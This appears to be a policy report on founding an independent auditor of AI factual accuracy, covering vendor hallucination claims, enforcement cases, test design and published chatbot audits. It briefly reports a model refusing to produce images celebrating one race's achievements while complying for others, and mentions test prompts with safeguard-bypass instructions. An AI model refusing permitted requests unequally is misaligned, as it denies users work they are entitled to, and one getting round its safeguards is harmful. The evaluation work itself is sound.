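# Designing an independent body to audit the factual accuracy of AI systems

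## What an AI accuracy auditor would do

An AI accuracy auditor is a permanent, independent organisation that tests how often AI systems get facts right and publishes the results. People now ask AI systems about medicines, tax rules and the news, and hospitals and law firms use them to draft documents that other people rely on. University groups, commercial testing firms and developers (the companies that make or sell AI systems) measure the accuracy of some systems, but no permanent public body has the job of doing so.

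Proposals for outside auditors of algorithms predate today's chatbots. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deb Raji, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, called for certified third-party auditors with a legal right of access to companies' systems, a board to oversee them, and a national system for reporting incidents. Raji was concerned with algorithms that get teachers fired or deny people credit. An accuracy auditor would have a narrower subject, the truth of what a system states, but it would also start with the problem that outsiders mostly don't know how a company's product performs, even if the company does.

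### A rate that hospitals could not check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that drafts a running summary of a patient's stay from the electronic record. In August 2023 the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries, for over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A hallucination here is, roughly, something the AI made up. The company guaranteed the low rate by contract, and its chief executive said it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries.

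Elsewhere in the same announcement, the company wrote the rate as "<.001", which is the same figure if read as a proportion. The advertising that Texas later objected to claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That is a hundred times lower, perhaps because critical errors are rarer than severe ones, because the software had improved, or because somebody misplaced a percent sign. A hospital comparing the two figures had no way to find out why they differed.

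It also could not realistically have run the test itself. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* covers a 2024 study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to check one AI-written summary. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a critical error, a checker has to read about 300,000 summaries and find no such error. At 92 minutes each, that would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would still take about 3,000 summaries without a critical error, and more than two years. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports that mistakes in AI-written clinical notes are hard to detect, so everyday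 use is not much of a check either.

Texas settled with Pieces in September 2024, by which time the company's software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) alleges that the company made false and misleading statements about products already in use at several hospitals. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The five-year agreement ended the dispute, but the two sides still disagreed about whether the rate was right.

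Public test results did little to help the customers of Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text at $49 a month for unlimited use and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 complaint, the company had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the marketing copy its customers typically submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had measured the 98.3% accuracy on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The students had posted all of this online, where any customer could have read it.

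Even the FTC confused two measures when it announced the proposed order against Workado in April 2025. It gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model detected. Its accuracy, the share of all texts, human and AI, that it sorted correctly, was 74.5%. Under the final order, Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detectors work. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that what would count as such evidence for an AI product is still unsettled. Enforcement was also slow. The advertisements had begun by November 2022 and ran until June 2024, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025.

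Both agencies challenged a company's claims about its product, whereas an accuracy auditor would measure the product's accuracy whether or not the company had made any claims about it.

### What the auditor measures

Factual reliability means how often an AI system's checkable statements are correct, and how often it abstains, or declines to answer, when it does not know. In a hospital summary, an abstention might read "the record contains no allergy information", where a worse tool would write "no known allergies", which would be unsafe for a doctor to act on.

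People often confuse two ratios. The error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses "hallucination rate" to mean wrong answers as a share of the questions the system did not answer correctly. If a system gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10, its error rate is 20% and its hallucination rate is 67%. Pieces used "hallucination rate" to mean errors per summary. The confusion persists. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covered a preprint that Bodanki and colleagues posted in August 2026 on an AI tool built into hospital records. The title omits the denominator, and a tool that hallucinates in twelve percent of summaries is very different from one that hallucinates in twelve percent of sentences.

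Reliability is separate from both safety and usefulness. A summary with the wrong date for a routine blood test is inaccurate but probably harmless, while accurate instructions for making a poison are dangerous. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarizes a hospital study published in May 2026. Physicians used the AI's text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges, and their burnout scores fell. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, reviewers rated 88 as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. None of these figures is an error rate. In the Bodanki preprint, doctors found the tool easy to use even though it regularly invented clinical details.

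Bias concerns whether a tool makes more errors for some groups than for others. An auditor can and probably should report error rates separately for groups such as patients who needed an interpreter. But a tool that is wrong equally often for every group can still be wrong too often to rely on.

The reason to keep the subject this narrow is that evidence can usually settle whether a statement is true, while reasonable people differ about harm and usefulness. The drawback is that a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is correct, and missing details were the main remaining concern in the May 2026 study. An auditor that counts only false statements would give full marks to a summary that leaves out the patient's blood thinner. To catch omissions, the auditor has to turn them into questions with right answers, such as whether the summary lists every current medicine.

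### Study, evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Vendors and journalists use these words loosely, and a buyer can draw quite different conclusions from each. Take a single hospital summary tool:

| Activity | Applied to the summary tool | What a hospital can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One-off study | Researchers check 200 summaries at one hospital and publish a paper | How that version did, on those patients, at that time |
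| Evaluation | A tester runs the tool on a set of records and counts the errors | A score, with no pass mark attached |
| Audit | An outside body tests the vendor's claim of under 0.1% severe errors and examines how the vendor counted | Whether the claim holds |
| Certification | A third party attests that the tool meets a published standard | The tool passed, in the version the certifier saw |
| Accreditation | A higher body finds the certifier competent and impartial | The certifier knows its job; nothing about the tool directly |

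This report takes its definitions of evaluation and audit from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses an AI system, while an audit is a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. A company can audit itself, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not find internal audits credible and that companies rarely share the results.

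Certification and accreditation have fixed meanings in an international vocabulary, ISO (2020), which its publisher reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It defines certification as "third-party attestation", as quoted in Gaia-X's *Certification*. The first party is the maker, the second is the buyer or user, and the third is independent of both. Pieces' rate was a first-party figure backed by a contract.

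Buyers should also look at what a certificate covers. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a US government report, describes how standards organisations have been writing rules for certifying how a company manages its AI and for the auditors who do the certifying. A hospital that sees a management certificate learns that the vendor has procedures, but not how many of the vendor's summaries are wrong.

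An accuracy auditor would mainly run evaluations and audits. It could add certification later, but a pass mark for truthfulness is hard to justify without several years of comparable scores. It would often need less access than Brundage and colleagues want for their auditors, who check safety and security and so need access to company records, staff and the insides of models. To test a public chatbot, an accuracy auditor can open an account and ask questions. The hospital tool is harder to test because the auditor would need real patient records, or convincing substitutes, and a cooperative hospital.

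### Why the body has to be permanent

A finding about an AI system goes out of date quickly because developers change the model and the software around it, and users change what they ask. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They recommend periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. For the summary tool, that would mean repeating the test whenever the vendor replaces the underlying model, though the hospital may not notice the change.

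Companies also change their names and owners. Workado used to be Content at Scale AI. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in September 2025 and launched SmarterNotes, and a hospital considering SmarterNotes could easily miss the connection with the Texas case. A permanent body would list the old results and their definitions under the new name, so that readers would not assume that a rate of 0.1% in one year and 0.001% in another measured the same thing.

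The weakest argument for permanence is reputation. A research team can publish a flawed accuracy study and move on to other work, while an auditor that reports every few months needs readers to believe its next report. But financial auditors and credit rating agencies also had reputations to lose, and that did not always keep them honest. A permanent body also has salaries to pay, and some who submitted comments for NTIA's report cautioned that formally independent auditors can still be "captured" by those who pay them.

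### Older bodies that do related work

Fact-checking organisations judge individual public claims, such as a minister's statistic or a viral post, for readers and for the platforms that carry the claims. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, launched in 2015, judges the fact-checkers by having outside assessors compare each applicant with a code of principles on fairness, sources, funding, method and corrections. A fact-check resembles one item in an accuracy test, since it has a statement, a verdict and the evidence. But fact-checkers pick claims because they are important or spreading fast, so the share they find false is a poor measure of how often the speaker is wrong. To measure how often an AI system is wrong, an auditor has to sample the system's claims.

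Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining all the available studies on a question by a method that the reviewers fix in advance. Cochrane, founded in Britain in 1993, does this for medical treatments, and the Campbell Collaboration has done it since 2000 for fields such as education, crime and social welfare. An accuracy auditor needs evidence synthesis most where the right answer is disputed, as it is for many questions about diet or drugs.

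In product standards, separate organisations write the rules, apply them and check those who apply them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards through committees of national members but certifies nobody. Testing laboratories such as UL (Underwriters Laboratories) judge whether products meet a standard, for manufacturers, buyers and insurers. National accreditation bodies, such as ONAC in Colombia, assess the laboratories and certifiers for everyone who relies on their certificates. A new accuracy auditor would probably have to write and apply its own rules, at least at first, which is a reason to have someone else check its work early.

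Public, nonprofit and commercial evaluation institutes test AI systems. Governments and donors set up most of the prominent ones to look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers addressed before release. Most of the institutes' remits do not cover everyday mistakes, such as a chatbot giving the wrong closing date for a benefits claim.

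### The founder's decisions

A founder who secures funding before designing the test will be tempted to design one that the funders like.

1. Which claims to test, and what counts as true. A summary can faithfully copy a mistake from the patient's record. The auditor must decide beforehand whether that is an error, and fix a reference answer, with its evidence, for every question.
2. How to build the test and calculate the error rate, including what an abstention scores.
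3. What to publish. Outsiders need enough of the method to judge it, but developers who see the questions can train their systems to pass, so the auditor needs a private test set that it keeps from them.
4. Who pays. Under an auditee-pays arrangement, the developer chooses its auditor and pays the bill.
5. Who sits on the board, and which conflicts of interest, meaning money or loyalties that could sway a judgement, rule a person out.
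6. Who checks the auditor, and who must act on its findings. Workado's customers had published test results within reach, and the subscriptions sold anyway.
7. How to spot and resist capture, the process by which a body comes to serve those it judges, or those with power over it, instead of the public.
8. Whether to found a new body at all, or to persuade an existing evaluation institute to take on the work.

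## Deciding which claims to test and what counts as true

Auditors should test a question only if they can defend the answer they mark as correct. That is easy for "What is the standard rate of VAT in the UK?" It is harder for "Do minimum wages reduce employment?", which economists have debated for decades. The answer to "Should the minimum wage go up?" depends on a person's values as well as on economics. People ask chatbots all three kinds of question, so auditors have to sort questions before writing a test.

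### Four classes of claim

Claims fall into four classes. Records or measurements settle the first, which includes tax rates, court dates and the heights of mountains. Claims in the second can't be looked up or measured directly, but strong evidence settles them. For example, studies agree that smoking causes lung cancer. The third class is uncertain on present evidence, and the fourth consists of value judgments.

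The audit body will have the most trouble drawing the line between strong and uncertain evidence. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) treats a question as settled if it is "uncontroversial among the vast majority of those who thoroughly investigate" it. Public controversy alone doesn't make a question uncertain. Evolution is settled by this standard because hardly anyone who has studied the evidence disputes it, even though some groups still do.

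An auditor can mark answers in the first two classes right or wrong. On uncertain questions, it can mark only whether the AI reports the uncertainty correctly. It should not mark the AI's opinions on matters of value, but it can check any facts the AI gives to support them.

| Question | Class | How to mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the standard rate of VAT in the UK? | Record | 20%, if that is still the rate on the day of the test |
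| How high is Mount Everest? | Measurement | 8,849 metres, give or take a metre |
| Is Everest the biggest mountain in the world? | Measurement, but ambiguous | Right if the answer makes clear that it means height above sea level |
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Strong evidence | Yes; "some studies suggest it may" is wrong |
| Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Strong evidence | No |
| Does promoting hand-washing reduce respiratory infections? | Uncertain, leaning yes | "Probably, by a modest amount" |
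| Do minimum wages reduce employment? | Uncertain | A flat yes or no is wrong |
| How common is life in the universe? | Uncertain | Any confident figure is wrong |
| Do masks slow the spread of respiratory viruses? | Uncertain | "Trials prove they do" and "trials prove they don't" are both wrong |
| Should schools require masks? | Value | No mark for the opinion; check the facts |

Evans and colleagues would fault a system for flatly denying that minimum wages have any effect on employment, but they would accept the same view if the system added that many people disagree. The auditor can also ask a related question that is easier to grade, such as what share of economists in a named survey expected job losses. That answer can be checked against the survey results.

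Penalizing overconfidence gives developers a reason to make their systems hedge everything. Evans and colleagues worry that AI statements will come with caveats that people ignore, as they ignore terms of service, and hope that irritated users will push developers to hedge less. An auditor can discourage hedging directly by marking needless hedges as errors, such as a hedge about whether smoking is harmful. The auditor also can't rely only on calibration, which means that statements given a 90% probability turn out true about 90% of the time. In an example from the same paper, a system gives 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. The system is perfectly calibrated but badly misleads anyone who relies on the false statement.

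Evans and colleagues suggest weighting each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely a listener is to interpret it that way. If four in five people take "biggest" to mean "tallest", answering "yes" to "Is Everest the biggest mountain?" would score 0.8. An auditor that writes its own questions can usually ask about height instead.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that accuracy usually means agreement with a dataset fixed in advance, which is not the same as truth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that many statements are vague or lack any consensus to check them against, and that biased judges could train models to please them. Both are right. An auditor measures agreement with its reference answers, and some of those will be wrong. In mid-2020, the World Health Organization still held that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets and close contact.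 An auditor that copied its reference answer from the WHO would have marked an AI wrong for saying the virus was airborne.

Every reference answer needs supporting evidence, a date and the name of whoever endorses it. Evans and colleagues would mark many judgements as provisional, keep re-evaluating them, and reverse a penalty if the penalised statement later proved true.

### Which questions deserve a place

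Even the first two classes contain far more questions than anyone could test. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the IFCN tells fact-checkers to choose claims mainly by their reach and importance. For an AI test, reach would mean how many people ask a question, and importance would mean how much a wrong answer could harm them. These criteria can conflict. Few people ask about the paracetamol dose for a small baby, but that question should rank above a popular one about film stars.

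The code also requires the same standard of evidence for equivalent claims, whoever makes them. An auditor would use the same reference answers and marking scheme for every developer, including any that funds it. It should also apply the same standard across subjects, so if it requires randomised trials to show that a herbal remedy works, it should require them for a drug company's pill.

The third rule is that a fact-checker must not "unduly concentrate" on any one side. AI systems don't belong to parties, but false beliefs are often more popular with one party than another. A system could do well on a test full of right-wing myths and still repeat left-wing ones. The auditor should draw questions from across politics, but it doesn't need equal numbers from each side, because false beliefs may not be evenly divided. The word "unduly" allows for an uneven split, though people may disagree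 about how uneven it can be.

The International Fact-Checking Network has fact-checkers publish a short statement of how they select claims, and encourages readers to send claims in. An auditor should do both, and set its selection rule before it sees any AI answers. If it chose questions after seeing which ones a company's chatbot got wrong, it could produce almost any error rate it wanted.

### Turning GRADE ratings into reference answers

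On many uncertain questions about health, evidence synthesis has already done much of the work. Cochrane and many bodies that write medical guidelines use a scale called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". Reviewers lower the rating if:

- the studies had flaws that could bias their results
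- the results disagree with each other
- the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question
- the data are too few for a precise estimate
- unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished.

Cochrane reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large. They match their wording to the rating, and an auditor could use the same wording.

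| Rating | What the reviewers think | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | "The drug reduces deaths" |
| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "The drug probably reduces deaths" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "The drug may reduce deaths" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "The evidence is very uncertain" |

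High-certainty findings would go into the strong-evidence class and the rest into the uncertain class. The auditor would check whether the AI gives the right direction of effect and whether it expresses about the right confidence. Trained reviewers sometimes differ by one level when rating the certainty of the same studies, so it would be harsh to fail an AI for writing "may" instead of "probably". It would be fairer, at least to begin with, to count a confidence error only when the gap is two levels or more.

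GRADE is less useful outside medicine and social programmes. It rates evidence about effects, so it can't help with claims about who invented something or whether there is life on other planets. A low rating means the effect could be quite different from the estimate, but many readers take it to mean there is no effect.

### The mask review

*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023), a Cochrane review, combined trials of masks, hand-washing and similar measures. Nine trials of masks in the community, with 276,917 participants, gave a risk ratio of 0.95 for illness resembling flu or COVID-19, meaning about 5% less illness in the mask groups than in the comparison groups. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.84 to 1.09, or from 16% less illness to 9% more. The reviewers rated the certainty as moderate and concluded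 that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference".

Many commentators summarized the Cochrane review's findings as "masks don't work". The Florida Department of Health (2023) included the review in the research materials for a committee meeting whose agenda included masking in schoolchildren. In March 2023 Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called the popular reading "inaccurate and misleading" in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). The review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. It could not show whether wearing a mask protects the wearer or other people.

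In the review's most heavily weighted trial, 42.3% of the intervention group wore masks, against 13.3% of the control group. Suppose a mask cut its wearer's risk by 30% and did nothing for anyone else. Average risk would then fall by 12.7% in the first group and 4.0% in the second, leaving only about 9% less illness in the intervention group. That is well inside the review's confidence interval. A trial like this could therefore show very little effect even if masks protected their wearers quite well.

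Soares-Weiser also apologised for the review's plain-language summary, which said that the reviewers were "uncertain" whether masks help, and planned to reword the summary and the abstract. Cochrane dropped the plan in June 2024, saying the changes would not affect the review's scientific integrity. The abstract therefore still reports a moderate-certainty finding of little or no difference, while the editor-in-chief's statement describes the results as inconclusive. An auditor would have to decide which of the two to treat as Cochrane's answer.

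It is best to split the question. An AI asked what the trials of promoting masks found should answer that they found little or no difference, and it can add the reviewers' moderate rating. An AI asked whether a mask protects the person wearing it should answer that these trials can't settle the matter. If a user asks only "Do masks work?", the auditor should accept either "probably little difference" or "inconclusive" as a summary of the trials, and reject any answer that claims certainty either way. This would still anger many people, which is a good reason to report scores on uncertain questions separately, so that a dispute over masks doesn't discredit the error rate on tax and drug doses.

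### An official arbiter of truth?

*Truthful AI* is the fullest proposal so far for institutions that judge whether AI systems tell the truth. It would judge systems by whether they avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would first decide how likely a statement is to be false, using everything now known. They would then decide whether a competent system could have recognised the problem, for example by testing other systems in the same situation. A sales AI might claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one kind. The claim would be negligent if nearly every comparable system would have been more truthful or would have admitted not knowing.

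An accuracy auditor can skip the second step. If a hospital summary lists the wrong allergy, that is an error however hard it was to avoid, and readers can compare scores to see whether other systems did better.

Evans and colleagues describe two main institutions. A certifier would test systems before release, which requires access to them and some assurance that the developer will release the same system that was tested. An adjudicator would rule on challenged statements after release, and would need records of the conversation and some power to punish. They also briefly mention organisations that try to get released systems to state falsehoods and then publish the results, as consumer protection bodies do with products. The accuracy auditor is closest to this last kind. It needs the least power, which helps answer the main objection.

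Such a body could become an official arbiter of truth. Evans and colleagues raise this risk themselves, citing the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and describe how it could happen. Politicians appoint sympathetic judges, whose slanted rulings become precedent for later ones. If the body also uses AI systems as judges after approving them itself, the slant could last a long time.

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems be free to express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A system could say that the Earth is flat, for example, if it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. They would base rulings on evidence, not precedent, and exempt human speech from the rules. They also suggest that several bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, would be harder for one group to control, although they concede that having more bodies raises the risk that someone captures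 at least one.

The reply about human speech is the weakest. If most people get their facts from a handful of AI systems, and developers train those systems to do well in audits, the auditor's mistakes will reach nearly everyone, even if the auditor has no legal power. The reply about evidence is stronger if outsiders can see and contest the evidence. Evans and colleagues would let developers submit evidence for a disputed statement and publish as much of the exchange as possible.

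They also want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they evaluate. They wrote in 2021 that groups of human experts outperformed AI on almost all questions, which is no longer a safe assumption. An auditor should leave out questions whose answers it can't check, even if a developer's system seems confident.

### Governments that define truth for AI

Some governments already have rules requiring AI to be truthful. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which is close to what an accuracy auditor would measure. The second, "ideological neutrality",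 forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order gives three examples of what went wrong, but only the first is a factual error. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in images, which an auditor could check against records. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but complied for other races, which is unequal treatment. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That is a moral judgement, so an auditor would not grade it.

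The order is still in force, but agencies apply it in different ways. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's memo on how to carry out the order, gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying policies. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In a May letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said federal agencies are obliged to enforce the two principles. The Pentagon called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October and supplied contract templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

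The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has moved the other way. An early draft of the GSA's contract clause let the government test a system's truthfulness without disclosing its testing methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). In August, Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in a later draft. The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops that phrase and asks for "reasonable efforts" at factual answers, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government can still run automated tests for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

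Vought has agencies ask vendors for, at a minimum, a usage policy, a summary document about the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. None of these measures how often a model is right. Accuracy scores are optional, and they come from the vendor. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects to this self-evaluation and to the light treatment of existing contracts. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing answers that repeated Holocaust denial talking points, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Without a published test, neither side could show how often Grok got its facts wrong.

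China's rules reach further because they cover AI services offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. The same article requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and bans false and harmful information, along with content that undermines national unity. An earlier draft had required all generated content to be true and accurate. The US executive order still says models "shall be truthful", but the GSA and China's regulators both ended up requiring effort, perhaps because no developer could guarantee that every answer is true.

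Chinese practice also makes abstentions harder to count. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. An auditor should record "I don't know" separately from "I can't discuss that", because counting these refusals as honest admissions of ignorance would reward censorship.

The IFCN won't admit organisations whose editorial work the state controls, and an auditor needs a similar rule for its reference answers. It can hardly avoid using official records for facts such as tax rates and government statistics, but it should never treat an agency's statement as sufficient evidence on a scientific question. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. An auditor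 that took its reference answer from that page would have had to mark down every AI system that correctly reported the research on the MMR vaccine.

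## Building the test and calculating the error rate

Two auditors can test the same chatbot in the same month and publish very different error rates without either making a mistake. They may have asked different questions, worded the same questions differently or counted different things as errors. An auditor should make these choices before collecting any answers.

### What four audits found

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest audits so far, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Some broadcasters added local questions, and journalists graded about 3,000 answers in all. They found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of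 the answers to the shared questions. Poor sourcing was the most common, in 31% of answers. Major accuracy issues, which included misquoting people, appeared in 20%.

Gemini did worst by far, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. For factual accuracy, the journalists found significant problems in 14% of Gemini's answers, the smallest share of any assistant, and in 20% of ChatGPT's, the largest. Adding misquotations puts all four assistants between 18% and 22%, so an auditor of factual reliability would have rated them roughly equal.

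NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading online. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten such claims, word each one three ways and put the 30 prompts to each chatbot. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time on average, according to NewsGuard (2025). The average for eleven chatbots was more than 28% in the January round of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard retested the same eleven chatbots in May, but its public page doesn't include a failure rate, and readers have to fill in a form to get the report.

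In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard worked with NPR, the American public radio network, to test six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the researchers asked each chatbot about every story twice, once neutrally and once as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

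Artificial Analysis uses far more questions and has an AI model do the grading. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) set 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, which models had to answer from memory, without web search. Only three of the 36 models got more questions right than wrong. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the newer version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have got about 12% wrong.

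| Audit | Questions | Systems | Grader | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | 30 common news questions | 4 free assistants with web search | 271 journalists | Any significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% (accuracy alone: 20%) |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, 3 wordings each | 11 chatbots | NewsGuard's analysts | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% |
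| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories, 2 wordings each | 6 chatbots with web search | NPR | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, latest results | Hard questions for experts | Models without web search | An AI model | A wrong answer | About 12% for the top scorer |

These failure rates are not comparable. NewsGuard asks only about claims it knows to be false, so its 28% is not the share of all news answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis keeps questions that are hard for current models, so a model would probably do better on the questions most people ask. In the EBU study, an answer with every fact right could still fail for lack of a source.

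NPR and NewsGuard graded answers differently, though their results look close. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the false story to a French magazine that had never published it, then said in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR sorts answers into debunked, muddled and failed, and did not count this answer as debunked. NewsGuard has no middle category and counts a false claim with a caveat as misinformation.

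The EBU figures are also getting old. When the EBU published them, it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2025). It was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), and no second round seems to have followed.

### Drawing the questions

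The choice of questions can affect the error rate more than the choice of chatbot. Not counting problems with sourcing, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" An auditor could get almost any rate between those two figures by changing the mix of questions.

The EBU sensibly began with the questions that BBC audiences searched for most, regardless of difficulty. It then kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered, which favours big stories with plenty of reliable sources. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often where reliable sources are scarce. The EBU's questions were therefore probably easier than a random sample of news questions.

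Ideally, the auditor would take a random sample of the questions people ask AI systems. But developers hold the records of those questions, and an auditor that relied on developers for them would let the companies choose the test questions. The auditor can approximate the sample with search data, questions sent to libraries and advice lines, and chat histories that volunteers donate. It should draw questions at random from that pool within each subject.

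If the auditor adds extra questions on high-stakes subjects, it has to weight the results by each subject's share of real use. Suppose half of a test is about medicines, which make up only 2% of real use. If a system gets 10% of the medicine questions wrong and 4% of the rest, its plain average is 7%, but a typical user would see an error rate of about 4.1%. The auditor should publish the 4.1% along with the 10% for medicines.

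Each question also needs exactly one right answer. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write questions from authoritative documents and then revise the vague ones. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The revision is much easier to grade, but few people would ask it that way. Where real questions are vague, I'd rather the auditor kept the real wording and accepted several reference answers.

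### Choosing the wording

NewsGuard writes each prompt for three kinds of user. The first asks innocently about the claim, the second assumes it is true and asks for more, and the third wants help spreading it, sometimes with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. NPR used only neutral and leading questions.

An auditor needs to test both neutral and leading wordings, since people often ask questions that rest on a mistake. A chatbot that writes propaganda in response to a hostile prompt may help to misinform others, but it has not misinformed the person who asked. If the auditor includes hostile prompts at all, it needs to calculate a separate error rate for them.

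Averaging the failure rates for the three types of prompt can mislead badly. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of neutral prompts, 25% of leading ones and 50% of hostile ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 28%. But if 90% of real questions are neutral, 9% leading and 1% hostile, users would see failures about 12% of the time. Google made a similar complaint about the NPR test, calling its queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair objection to treating the result as an everyday error rate, but not to testing how chatbots handle propaganda.

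### Collecting the answers

The auditor can type questions into the consumer product or send them to the underlying model through an API, the interface programmers use. With an API, the auditor can fix the model version and settings and run thousands of questions overnight. But people who use the consumer product also get web search, hidden instructions from the developer and sometimes a different model, any of which can change the answer, so the headline error rate should come from that product with its default settings. The API is better suited to frequent checks between rounds.

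Different products from the same company need separate tests. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, run on Gemini, but the EBU treated them as a different experience and left them out. In the NPR test, AI summaries from three search engines debunked false stories less often than the chatbots did. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the queries. An auditor should record missing summaries separately, because dropping them from the count hides how often the product gave no answer.

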